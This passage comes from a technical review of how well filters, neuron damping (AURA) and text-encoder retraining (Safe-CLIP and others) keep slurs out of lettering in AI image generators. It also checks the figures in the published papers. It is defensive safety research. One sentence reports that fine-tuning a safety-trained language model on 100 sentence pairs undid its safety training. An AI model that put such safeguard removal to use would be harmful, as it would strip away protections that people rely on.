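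OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The prompt filter caught 77.2% of these, the check on the picture caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. They mostly missed different pictures. Both missed 27 of the 685, compared with about 20 if their mistakes had been unrelated. This is a good argument for using both kinds of filter, and it weakens any argument for rejecting either one because it fails on its own.

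These rates can't be compared with those of the moderation tools above, because the prompts were different and an AI system, rather than a group of people, decided which pictures broke the rules. A grader and a filter from the same company may well miss the same things.

The April card also covers a mode in which a reasoning model plans the picture first. OpenAI trained this model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In this mode, 6.7% of pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% without it. Safety training for a language model seems to have affected the images here, although through the plan and not through the network that draws them. The pictures that broke the rules were harder to catch, and the two filters together found 87.5% of them.

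In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reported results for two newer models, Sunburst and Flare. A language model now checks the prompt, where the earlier system used simpler classifiers. With Sunburst, 77.0% of hostile prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The last figure was 1.64% for the April system, but the difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

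The system blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and answered 10.4% with a safe picture, while it blocked only 11.9% of hateful prompts and answered 87.7% with a safe picture. The share of hateful prompts that got through was 0.36%, the same as in April. Slurs on signs presumably fall under hate, but neither card has a separate check or score for offensive words in a picture. If few of the test prompts asked for lettering, the low overall rate could hide a higher rate for those that did.

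OpenAI does check the text in pictures for a different danger, harmful instructions. In April, it asked for pictures such as infographics that might help a beginner make a biological toxin, and an expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be of some use. For the September models, OpenAI reused tests of biological and hacking knowledge from its language models. The image generators wrote their reasoning and answers inside the picture, and OpenAI graded only the final answer. Neither model reached the level OpenAI classes as high risk, but OpenAI applied the stricter biological safeguards anyway.

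Those safeguards include a version of OpenAI's biological safety rules for text, adapted for pictures. In April, the company used 772 pictures to test the monitor that enforces these rules. It found that the monitor did about as well as its monitors for text, but published no figures. This is the closest either card comes to showing that a text filter works on text embedded in a current generator's pictures. However, the test pictures contain whole explanations, which give a monitor much more information than a single misspelled word does.

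Google describes its checks in more general terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, a model card, mentions a range of evaluations and "red teaming", or deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output. It refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the language model the image generator is based on, for the rules on acceptable use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a smaller model that has the same arrangement and can reply with text as well as pictures.

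### Measuring what a safety method does to lettering

A filter either flags a picture or lets it through, so counting its decisions is enough to judge it. A method that changes the generator itself can do partial damage. It may blur a slur, drop a letter from it or replace it with another word, and it may do the same to harmless words. ToxicBench therefore includes measures for comparing a generator before and after a change.

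Kumar and colleagues draw every prompt twice, once with the original generator and once with the modified one. They use the same random noise both times, because different noise might change the spelling by chance. They then read both pictures with EasyOCR, an OCR program, and compare the results with the word in the prompt.

The simplest comparison is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one piece of text into another. Suppose a user requests a newspaper with the word "truck", and the OCR program reads "the daily truk news". The edit distance is 16, counting spaces: one edit to insert the missing "c" and fifteen to delete the surrounding text. This score suggests complete failure, even though the generator got only one letter of the requested word wrong.

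NGramLD corrects for this. It splits the text from the picture into stretches at most one word longer than the request, calculates the edit distance from the requested word to each stretch, and keeps the smallest. For "truck", the candidates are the four single words and the three neighbouring pairs. The best match is "truk", which is one edit away, so NGramLD is 1.

The first version of the paper also uses F1, which combines two proportions: how much of the text in the picture belongs to the requested word (precision) and how much of the requested word appears in the picture (recall). The formula is

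F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the newspaper example, four of the sixteen letters in the picture match the request, so precision is 0.25. Four of the five requested letters appear, so recall is 0.8, and F1 is about 0.38. Like the plain edit distance, F1 penalises a generator for filling the rest of the newspaper with text.

The remaining two measures concern the whole picture. KID, the kernel inception distance, uses an image-recognition network to compare the set of pictures from before the change with the set from after it. A low value means the two sets look alike, but KID doesn't measure which set is better. It also seems insensitive here, since in Kumar and colleagues' results it mostly falls between 0.048 and 0.068, both for methods that garbled the lettering and for one case in which the lettering hardly changed.

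CLIP-Score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The researchers report it only for harmless words, because a successful method should break the match for offensive ones. Spelling errors barely affect the score. In one of their tests, the average harmless word gained more than two letter errors, but CLIP-Score fell only from 91.70 to 91.48. A method can therefore badly misspell harmless words while leaving both KID and CLIP-Score almost unchanged.

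### Comparing damage to slurs with damage to harmless words

A good method should produce a large rise in NGramLD for offensive words and almost none for harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues list both figures, and for their own method they also subtract the final score for harmless words from the final score for offensive ones. That subtraction ignores any difference between the two groups at the start. The selectivity ratio, which they do not use, avoids the problem by comparing the rises:

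selectivity ratio = (rise in NGramLD for NSFW words) / (rise in NGramLD for harmless words).

If a method adds three letter errors to the average slur and one and a half to the average harmless word, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the method damages slurs and harmless words equally, and a ratio below 1 means it damages harmless words more.

The ratio can be misleading without the rises themselves. A method that adds 0.2 errors to slurs and 0.1 to harmless words also has a ratio of 2, even though it has almost no effect. When the rise for harmless words is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and a tiny measurement error can double it. Stable Diffusion 3 has two different starting values, so it is safer to take the before and after figures from the same table.

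Neither NGramLD nor the ratio measures whether people can still read the word. "Bolt" is one edit away from "belt" but is a different word, while "beeeelt" is three edits away and still easy to read as "belt". If the word is offensive, the first kind of change removes the insult with an NGramLD of only 1, but the second leaves it readable with an NGramLD of 3.

Chance matches distort the scores of short words. If the requested word is "hill" and the generator produces a page of text without it, a single "will" on the page lowers NGramLD to 1. Word length also limits how high the score can normally go. A blank sign, the ideal result for a slur, would score only 4 for a four-letter word, while a long word can score 4 with most of its letters still correct.

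The measures also depend on the OCR program. If a method makes the letters so wavy that EasyOCR can't read them but people still can, the measures count the word as removed. Kumar and colleagues' user study is a useful check because it records what people say they can recognise.

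## Damping the neurons linked to toxic language

AURA is the only safety method from language models that Kumar and colleagues tried inside an image generator. Suau and colleagues at Apple developed it to turn down the neurons in a trained language model that respond more strongly to toxic text than to harmless text. It requires no further training. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's output.

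### How AURA works in a language model

AURA first runs the language model on 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless Wikipedia comments. For each comment, it records each neuron's highest response to any token. It does this only for neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and ignores the attention layers.

Suau and colleagues then treat each neuron as if it were a toxicity classifier and calculate its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AURA multiplies the response of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

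α = 1 − 2 (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 picks out the toxic comment three times out of four. Its α is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so AURA reduces a response of 6 to 3. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its response. The best detectors in the models that Suau and colleagues tested had an α of about 0.2 to 0.3, so AURA silenced none of them completely.

Developers can build these factors into the model's weights, so the model runs as fast as before and there is no separate filter for users to switch off. But the damping applies to every input, including harmless ones, so AURA can work well only if the damped neurons matter much more for toxic text than for ordinary text.

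Damping the neurons linked to toxic language reduces toxicity in language models. The table shows the effect on six models. Toxicity is the probability that a model writes at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at the same prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| Language model | Toxicity, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
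|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.07 → 28.11 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 5.98 → 6.32 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.00 → 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.39 → 7.63 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 → 0.218 | 5.98 → 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.24 → 6.96 |

The damage to Falcon-7B was selective. Its perplexity on insulting comments nearly doubled, from 190.5 to 361.0, while its perplexity on Wikipedia rose by about 6%.

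Human raters found continuations from models treated with AURA less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%, but they also found them less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. AURA also lowered Falcon-7B's score on a trivia test from 38.2% to 22.7%. Some of that drop came from correct answers that were too wordy for the automatic marking, but a drop of about 9 points remained after Suau and colleagues allowed for this.

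### Two cruder alternatives, Det0 and Damp

Det0 sets the strongest toxicity detectors to zero. Damp multiplies them all by the same constant, however well each one detects toxicity. Both methods require choosing how many neurons to change, and Damp also requires choosing the constant.

On MPT-7B, with the best settings Suau and colleagues found, Det0 reduced toxicity by a factor of only 1.1. Damp reduced it by a factor of 2.3 but raised perplexity by 0.92, while AURA reduced it by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by only 0.34. AURA's main advantage is that it needs no search for settings. When the researchers applied Det0 or Damp to every neuron that scored above 0.5, perplexity rose above 1,000 and the model became useless. Most of those neurons score barely above chance and presumably have other functions, which AURA leaves almost intact.

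Det0 did better than AURA on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, where it cut toxicity by factors of 3.7 and 2.9. Suau and colleagues suspect this is because both models use a newer design of feed-forward layer. So even among language models, the best way to treat the neurons depends on the architecture.

The researchers also damped randomly chosen neurons, which raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged. The reduction in toxicity therefore came from damping the neurons AURA selects, not from general damage to the model.

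### Moving AURA into an image generator

Kumar and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia comments with toxic and harmless prompts from the training half of ToxicBench. They recorded each neuron's response at every noise-removal step and kept the highest. The AUROC score and the damping factor stayed the same.

They also applied AURA to the queries, keys and values of attention layers, which the original method does not damp. They damped all three in the backbones of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but only the keys and values, which carry information from the prompt, in SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Infinity. They list the backbone's feed-forward layers as a target in every generator, but their published results for FLUX and DeepFloyd IF cover only attention. In Stable Diffusion 3, they also tried damping the feed-forward layers of the CLIP text encoder.

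### What happened to the lettering

The table shows how much NGramLD, the number of wrong letters in the requested word, rose for offensive and harmless words. It also gives the F1 score in per cent. Some of the differences in the paper have the wrong sign, so those in the table are the "after" values minus the "before" values. A selectivity ratio of 1 means equal damage to both kinds of word.

| Generator and layers damped | F1, NSFW words | F1, harmless words | Rise in NGramLD, NSFW | Rise in NGramLD, harmless | Selectivity ratio |
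|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, text encoder (feed-forward) | 92.6 → 59.1 | 90.0 → 57.1 | 2.33 | 1.95 | 1.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, attention | 92.6 → 55.7 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 2.56 | 2.20 | 1.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, feed-forward | 92.6 → 57.8 | 90.0 → 50.2 | 2.49 | 2.34 | 1.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, attention and feed-forward | 92.6 → 54.5 | 90.0 → 53.6 | 2.61 | 2.78 | 0.94 |
| FLUX, attention | 97.4 → 95.8 | 99.3 → 96.0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
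| SDXL, attention | 42.5 → 34.7 | 43.7 → 35.8 | 2.64 | 3.50 | 0.75 |
| SDXL, feed-forward | 42.5 → 32.8 | 43.7 → 33.4 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| SDXL, attention and feed-forward | 42.5 → 30.9 | 43.7 → 31.2 | 2.52 | 3.86 | 0.65 |
| DeepFloyd IF, attention | 84.4 → 81.9 | 84.3 → 82.1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.67 |
| Infinity, attention | 76.1 → 64.9 | 77.8 → 64.7 | 1.57 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| Infinity, feed-forward | 76.1 → 62.7 | 77.8 → 66.4 | 1.82 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
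| Infinity, attention and feed-forward | 76.1 → 65.5 | 77.8 → 62.5 | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, AURA garbled offensive and harmless words almost equally. With AURA applied to the attention layers, harmless words averaged 3.90 wrong letters and offensive words 3.56, partly because the harmless words had more errors to begin with. In one treated image, a sign that should have read "Spread joy" was missing the "r". On SDXL, AURA garbled harmless words at least as much as offensive ones.

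AURA changed almost nothing on FLUX, where the slurs stayed fully legible. DeepFloyd IF has the highest ratio in the table, but that ratio means little because AURA added an average of only 0.25 letter errors per slur.

In Infinity, the one generator that does not work by removing noise, AURA added about one and a half times as many errors to slurs as to harmless words. F1 scores don't confirm that it affected slurs more. When Kumar and colleagues damped both kinds of layer, which gave the best ratio, F1 fell by 15.3 points for harmless words and only 10.6 for offensive ones. Even if the ratio is taken at face value, AURA added more than one error per harmless word.

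Kumar and colleagues are inconsistent about which layers produced their main result. In both versions of the paper, they write that the AURA figures they compare with other methods come from the text encoder's feed-forward layers, but those figures, 2.56 and 2.20, are the ones for the backbone's attention layers. In an appendix to the first version, they also call the attention layers the best place to apply AURA, so the main text is probably wrong. This doesn't change the verdict on AURA, because the two sets of figures are so close. But in the first version, they cite the text encoder's supposed success as a reason to retrain it, and a difference between ratios of 1.19 and 1.16, with no margins of error, doesn't support that choice.

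### Damping a single layer harder

Kumar and colleagues also compared AURA with Damp on layer 10 alone of Stable Diffusion 3, which they call the most influential layer. It is presumably the layer that Staniszewski and colleagues had found to control the wording. Both methods changed the same neurons.

| Treatment of layer 10 | Rise in NGramLD, NSFW | Rise in NGramLD, harmless | Change in F1, NSFW | Change in F1, harmless |
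|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Damp, factor 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Damp, factor 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −8.4 | −8.5 |
| Damp, factor 0.15 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −18.7 | −18.0 |

They conclude that Damp is no better than AURA, which is a little harsh. At a factor of 0.15, Damp on one layer added nearly as many errors to slurs as AURA did across the attention layers, and fewer to harmless words (1.6 against 2.20). The selectivity ratio was 1.5. But F1 fell equally for both kinds of word, and the score for how well harmless pictures matched their prompts fell from 91.7 to 86.7, a much larger drop than with AURA.

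Damp with a factor of 0.50 had a small but visible effect, while AURA had none. Damp at this setting treats every selected neuron the way AURA treats one with an AUROC of 0.75, so most of the selected neurons in layer 10 probably score well below 0.75. The layer that matters most for the wording therefore seems to contain few neurons that distinguish slurs from harmless words well.

### Two explanations for the failure

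This fits the idea that mostly different neurons detect an offensive word and spell it. A language model predicts each word from the text so far, and toxic text tends to continue with more toxic text, so a neuron that responds to an insult may also make another insult more likely. An image generator only has to copy the word, and the neurons that help with copying probably do so for every word.

When damping makes an insult less likely in a language model, other words become more likely, and the sentence can remain fluent. The image generator is still instructed to write one particular word, and AURA doesn't replace that word in the instruction, so a weaker signal is likely to produce bad spelling instead of a different word.

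Alternatively, AURA could work, but Kumar and colleagues may have adapted it badly. A neuron in the backbone of Stable Diffusion 3 can respond to many patches of the picture at many steps, and its highest response may come from the panda's fur at a step when the sign is still noise. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this worry in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a later paper from the same group at Apple. They found that averaging a neuron's responses over tokens was more robust than taking the maximum, as AURA does. Their method, which shifts activations as well as scaling them, worked on both language models and image generators. In image generators, it controlled style and kept unwanted objects out of the picture, but they did not test it on lettering.

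However, taking the maximum over steps can't explain all of the failures. The text encoder reads the prompt only once, before any noise removal, so AURA works there almost exactly as it does in a language model, yet the selectivity ratio was still only 1.19. In SDXL, the keys and values come from the same prompt vectors at every step, so pooling over steps doesn't affect them, but damping them still damaged harmless words more than slurs.

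AURA also works on models that take images as input. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applied the same score and proportional damping to models that answer questions about images. It still used each neuron's maximum activation, now taken over image and text tokens together, and damped only neurons above a chosen AUROC threshold. The average share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, not simply because the models refused more often. Since these models still output text, the result suggests that AURA's trouble in image generators comes from the switch to image output.

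The evidence therefore favours the first explanation, that detecting and spelling are largely separate. But the first version of Kumar and colleagues' paper has no control like the one Suau and colleagues ran, in which they damped random neurons. If random damping garbled Stable Diffusion 3's lettering just as badly, AURA's choice of neurons would not matter there, and the experiment would show only that the generator is fragile.

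### Safety neurons shared between text and pictures

Related research looks for neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. These safety neurons have the opposite effect to the ones AURA damps, so silencing them makes a model less safe. If the same neurons handled harmful content in both text and images, safety training on text would be more likely to transfer to image generation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for safety neurons in ten vision-language models, which accept pictures and text but answer in text. They first looked for neurons whose activity separated harmful requests that the model refused from safe ones that it answered, which is close to what AURA does. They then tested for a causal effect by replacing a neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and checking whether this reduced refusals more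 than the same change to a control neuron. Because other neurons can take over from silenced ones, they repeated the search three times.

The first stage left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model. Over all three rounds, an average of 88 neurons passed the causal test for text, although the test had a fixed budget and may not have covered every candidate. This is further reason to doubt that neurons that detect harm also control how the model responds to it. AURA has no such test, and adding one based on the letters in the finished picture would improve it.

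For pictures, the same search found between zero and nine neurons per model, compared with 48 to 130 for text. Silencing the picture neurons made no consistent difference on new pictures, but silencing the text neurons reduced refusals by about 20 percentage points on average when the models saw a harmful picture with a neutral question. So harmful pictures engage the safety mechanism for text to some extent, and there is little sign of a separate, compact one for pictures. Li and colleagues caution that a mechanism for pictures may rely on many neurons acting together, which their search would miss. Over four-fifths of the harmful pictures in the search also came from one dataset.

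All ten models refused more often when a picture contained a harmful request in writing than when it showed something harmful. With the same neutral question, refusal rates ranged from 62% to 100% for the written requests and from 10% to 93% for the harmful scenes. Vision-language models can apparently apply much of what they learned from text to writing in pictures.

Other papers from 2026 report more sharing of safety neurons across kinds of input. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* reports a moderate overlap between safety neurons for images and for text, and some transfer between the two. *SafeNexus* (2026) identifies neurons common to several kinds of input and reports that masking them weakened the model's defences against all of them. *One Anchor for All* (2026) bases further safety training on a similar set. The disagreement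 may be partly about definitions, since *SafeNexus* and *One Anchor for All* take the neurons that two or more sets have in common, while Li and colleagues kept the accompanying question neutral and required each neuron to affect refusals by itself.

Shared neurons alone would not make an image generator safe. Li and colleagues found 105 text safety neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the model that Qwen-Image uses as its text encoder. Qwen-Image probably contains similar neurons, but it generated many unsafe images in Poppi and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues identified the neurons by their effect on the first word of a reply, and Qwen-Image does not use its encoder to generate replies.

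## Retraining the text encoder

If a text encoder doesn't generate replies, training can make it safer only by changing the vectors it passes to the backbone. Several research groups have retrained encoders this way without changing the backbone.

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP to give an unsafe prompt almost the same vector that the original encoder gives a cleaned-up version of the prompt. A request for a bloody fight in a street should then produce a picture of an ordinary street. The target vectors come from the original encoder because the backbone learned to generate images from that encoder's vectors.

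### The ViSU dataset

This kind of training needs a safe counterpart for every unsafe prompt, so Poppi and colleagues built ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), a dataset of 165,000 sets of four items: a safe picture, its caption, an unsafe caption related in meaning to the safe one, and an unsafe picture that matches the unsafe caption. The safe pictures and captions come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

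To get the unsafe captions, they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a language model with safety training, on 100 hand-checked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences. This was enough to undo the safety training. They then used DPO to encourage captions that were both unsafe and close in meaning to the originals. They made the pictures with an image generator trained on NSFW material.

The captions cover twenty categories, including hate, violence, nudity and theft. Twenty people checked 1,000 of the sets and agreed that 89.6% of the unsafe captions and 73.2% of the unsafe pictures were unsafe. Nearly all the example captions in the paper describe scenes rather than words for the generator to draw. Training on such captions gives the encoder many examples of violence but very few of insults written on signs.

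### Redirecting unsafe prompts and preserving safe ones

Write T for the encoder in training and T₀ for a frozen copy of the original. Let t be a safe caption and t* its unsafe partner. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two terms of the loss are

redirection: −cos( T(t*), T₀(t) )

preservation: −cos( T(t), T₀(t) ).

The first term falls as the vector for the unsafe caption approaches the original vector for its safe partner. The second rises if the vectors for safe captions drift from their original values. Two more terms work on whole batches. One pulls each unsafe caption towards its own safe picture and away from the other pictures in the batch, and the other keeps safe captions matched to their pictures in the same way. All four have counterparts for CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use to read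 prompts.

Poppi and colleagues removed some of these terms to see what each contributed. They gave the encoder unsafe captions and counted how often the top search result was the matching safe picture. This happened 2.0% of the time with the original CLIP and 8.0% with Safe-CLIP. Training without the redirection terms gave 1.6%, so further training on safe material alone did not help. Training without the cosine terms gave 8.2%, but searches with safe captions got worse, with the right picture in the top ten 78.5% of the time instead of 81.8%.

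Cleaning the original training data helped much less than redirection. In a search that mixed real nude pictures with 10,000 ordinary ones, the top result for an unsafe caption was a nude picture 57.1% of the time with CLIP, 55.6% with a similar model trained on filtered data, and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP.

### Results on unsafe scenes

To test image generation, the researchers put the new encoder into two versions of Stable Diffusion and used NudeNet and Q16 to detect unsafe images. The table shows the rate of unsafe images for two sets of prompts. I2P contains 4,703 prompts written by users of image generators, and the ViSU prompts are unsafe captions held back from training.

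| Generator | Prompts | Original encoder | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ViSU | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | I2P | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | ViSU | 30.2% | 2.2% |

Safe-CLIP nearly eliminated unsafe output on ViSU, but the same language model wrote the training and test captions. I2P is a better guide to how the encoder would perform in use, because people wrote its prompts. On I2P, about three-fifths of the unsafe output remained in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nearly half in 2.0.

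Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each noise-removal step away from unsafe concepts, did better than Safe-CLIP on I2P at its strongest setting, with an unsafe-output rate of 13.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But it also made ordinary pictures worse, raising their FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real photographs, from 14.7 to 19.2, versus 15.7 with Safe-CLIP. Combining the two methods doesn't always help. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, adding Safe-CLIP to the strongest setting raised the unsafe-output rate on I2P from 12.4% to 16.6%.

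Since NudeNet and Q16 judge only scenes, these experiments give no information about embedded text.

### Safe-CLIP's effect on lettering

Kumar and colleagues tested Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion 3. They trained it on ViSU with ten weightings of two loss terms, one that redirects unsafe captions and one that preserves safe ones. In the AAAI paper, they report one of these settings and conclude that Safe-CLIP damages harmless words nearly as much as offensive ones.

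That conclusion rests on inconsistent figures. According to the AAAI table, NGramLD went from 1.70 to 0.95 for harmless words, a change of 2.65, and from 1.00 to 1.87 for offensive words, a change of 2.87. In both cases, the reported "change" is the sum of the before and after values, as it is in all ten settings in the appendix. The "after" value for harmless words can't be right, because it would mean that Safe-CLIP improved their spelling, while the first version shows their F1 score falling from 90.0 to 61.5.

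Someone may have swapped the last two columns. The scores after treatment would then be 2.65 for harmless words and 2.87 for offensive ones, with rises of only 0.95 and 1.87. That gives a selectivity ratio of about 2, which would make Safe-CLIP considerably more selective than AURA on the same generator. Or the changes may be correct and the "after" values wrong because someone subtracted the starting score instead of adding it. The ratio would then be 1.08, as Kumar and colleagues' conclusion implies. The table compares the two explanations for four of the ten settings.

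| Weights (preserve, redirect) | Rises as printed: harmless, NSFW | Ratio | Rises if columns are swapped: harmless, NSFW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 2.10, 2.21 | 1.05 | 0.40, 1.21 | 3.03 |
| 0.4, 0.5 (chosen in the first version) | 2.75, 2.77 | 1.01 | 1.05, 1.77 | 1.69 |
| 0.6, 0.7 (chosen in the AAAI version) | 2.65, 2.87 | 1.08 | 0.95, 1.87 | 1.97 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 3.60, 3.75 | 1.04 | 1.90, 2.75 | 1.45 |

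A correction elsewhere in the paper is evidence against the swap. In the first version, AURA's figures for offensive words had the same fault, with 1.00 before, 1.56 after and a change of 2.56. The AAAI version keeps the change of 2.56 and corrects the "after" value to 3.56. If Safe-CLIP's row contains the same error, its printed changes are right. But Kumar and colleagues did not correct that row, so the evidence is weak.

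The other measures also suggest fairly equal damage. At the setting in the AAAI paper, F1 fell by 28.5 points for harmless words and 31.4 for offensive ones, and the plain edit distance rose by 6.60 and 7.94 respectively. Both measures count stray text, so they can't rule out a ratio of 2 in the damage to the word alone. Safe-CLIP plausibly harms both kinds of word about equally, but this is much less certain than it is for AURA.

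Even if the claim is correct, the experiment is not a fair test of the training method. Safe-CLIP was trained on captions of unsafe scenes, but Kumar and colleagues tested it on slurs in quotation marks. They trained their own methods on ToxicBench but not Safe-CLIP. The preservation terms had the same problem, because they used COCO captions, which describe photographs and do little to train an encoder to preserve the spelling of quoted words.

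Safe-CLIP's losses may also not control everything the generator uses. They compare one summary vector per caption, the one that CLIP matches with pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a separate vector for each token, and those can change while the summary vector stays almost the same. This may not matter much for the gist of a scene, but lettering depends on finer detail.

### Training on offensive words

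In the first version of their paper, presented at a workshop in 2025, Kumar and colleagues trained CLIP on the offensive words directly. Each training item was a pair of prompts that differed only in the word to be drawn, such as the panda template with a slur and the same template with its harmless partner. The loss rewards a high cosine similarity between

T(offensive prompt) and T₀(harmless prompt),

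where T is again the encoder in training and T₀ the frozen original. This is the text half of Safe-CLIP's redirection term, applied to different data. The partners' closeness in meaning and grammar was meant to help here, since the encoder has less far to move each vector and so less reason to disturb others.

The researchers trained each of Stable Diffusion 3's two CLIP encoders for 20 passes through the data. They left out the third encoder, T5, so that it could not pass the offensive word on to the backbone. The results depend heavily on which measure is used.

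| Measure | Offensive words | Harmless words |
|---|---|---|
| NGramLD | 1.00 → 3.05 | 1.70 → 2.45 |
| Edit distance | 1.40 → 5.96 | 2.30 → 6.95 |
| F1 | 92.6 → 69.1 | 90.0 → 60.0 |

The method is clearly selective when measured by NGramLD. It added an average of 2.05 errors to each offensive word and 0.75 to each harmless one, a ratio of 2.7. But the edit distance rose by about the same amount for both, and F1 fell more for harmless words (30 points) than for offensive ones (23.5 points).

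Stray lettering could explain the disagreement, because NGramLD mostly ignores it. The gap between edit distance and NGramLD roughly measures the amount of extra text. It grew from 0.6 to 4.5 characters for harmless words and from 0.4 to 2.9 for offensive ones. The treated generator therefore seems to have spelled "truck" nearly as well as before but surrounded it with unrequested letters, which someone making a poster would regard as damage.

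The loss contains no preservation term, which may be part of the cause. Harmless prompts pass only through the frozen encoder, to provide targets, so the loss never measures how the new encoder handles them. Safe-CLIP has such a term, and a simple experiment would be to add it here, using harmless ToxicBench prompts in place of COCO captions.

The choice of test words also favors the method. According to an appendix in the later version, the harmless words used for scoring are 100 random words from GPT-4 rather than the carefully matched partners. They average 1.10 tokens, compared with 2.69 for the offensive test words, so some of the ratio may come from the difference in length. The same is true of the ratios for AURA and Safe-CLIP.

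A higher NGramLD also doesn't show what replaced the slur. If training worked perfectly, the generator would draw the harmless partner word, which often differs from the slur by only a few letters. An average of 3.05 errors could therefore mean a legible harmless word or a garbled slur. Checking the pictures for the partner word would distinguish the two, but Kumar and colleagues report only the distance from the offensive word. They also print one treated picture in which an offensive phrase is still easy to read.

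### Comparison with training the backbone

Kumar and colleagues later dropped the encoder method and instead fine-tuned the backbone layers that produce lettering. In a footnote to the AAAI paper, they write that training CLIP "consistently underperformed" this approach and doesn't suit every generator.

The published figures only partly support the first point. On Stable Diffusion 3, backbone training added 3.63 errors to offensive words and 2.07 to harmless ones, a ratio of 1.75. It therefore removes offensive words more thoroughly than encoder training but less selectively. It also lowered the CLIP-Score for harmless pictures by 6.3 points, compared with 0.4 for encoder training.

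Kumar and colleagues score each method by subtracting the rise for harmless words from the rise for offensive ones. An appendix lists scores of 1.40 for the encoder and 2.10 for the backbone, but the printed rises give 1.30 for the encoder and, in the AAAI table, 1.56 for the backbone. The backbone still scores higher, but by less than the appendix indicates. Which method is better depends on whether a developer cares more about removing slurs or about keeping other lettering intact.

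### Newer methods for encoders

Later work on encoders has concentrated on making them robust to prompts designed to get around safeguards. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) moves the vectors of unsafe prompts into regions calculated to be safe, while holding the vectors of safe prompts in place. It also neutralises the meaning of "nudity". An outside summary of the paper gives unsafe-output rates of 0.52% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.47% on FLUX.1.

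*SafeText* (2025) includes a loss that doesn't require a matching safe prompt for each unsafe one. It trains the text encoder to produce a vector for an unsafe prompt that is at right angles to the original encoder's vector. On four collections of unsafe prompts, including I2P, SafeText's removal rate was between 98.7% and 99.4%, compared with 79.6% to 86.7% for ESD, which retrains the backbone.

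A loss of this kind suits a prompt that is unsafe as a whole better than one with a single bad word. In the panda template, only the slur is harmful, and the user should still get a panda with a sign. Training towards a harmless twin keeps the rest of the prompt as it was, but pushing the whole prompt away from its original meaning may not.

*SafeR-CLIP* (2025) tries to keep more of CLIP's general knowledge than Safe-CLIP does. It uses a version of ViSU with 169,000 sets and checks the result on 11 image-recognition benchmarks. The most recent of these methods, *TEA* (2026), fine-tunes the encoder on AI-written captions describing nudity and tests it on published sets of adversarial prompts.

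Other methods leave the encoder's weights unchanged and alter its output while the generator runs. One adds a steering direction to the encoder's activations. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na and colleagues (2025) instead predict the finished picture partway through generation, score how safe it looks, and adjust the prompt's vectors to improve the score. They tested this on nudity, violence and the imitation of artists' styles. In principle, the score could come from software that reads the words in the predicted picture. But letters become legible late in generation, so there might be little to read while adjusting the vectors can still change the picture.

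All of this work targets depicted content. Safe-CLIP appears to be the only one of these encoders tested on embedded text, and people other than its developers ran that test. The newer methods' high removal rates are no reason to expect better results on embedded text, because Safe-CLIP also did very well on ViSU's scenes, but its effect on embedded text was either indiscriminate or, on a more favorable reading of the table, only moderately selective.

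### Encoders that the training does not reach

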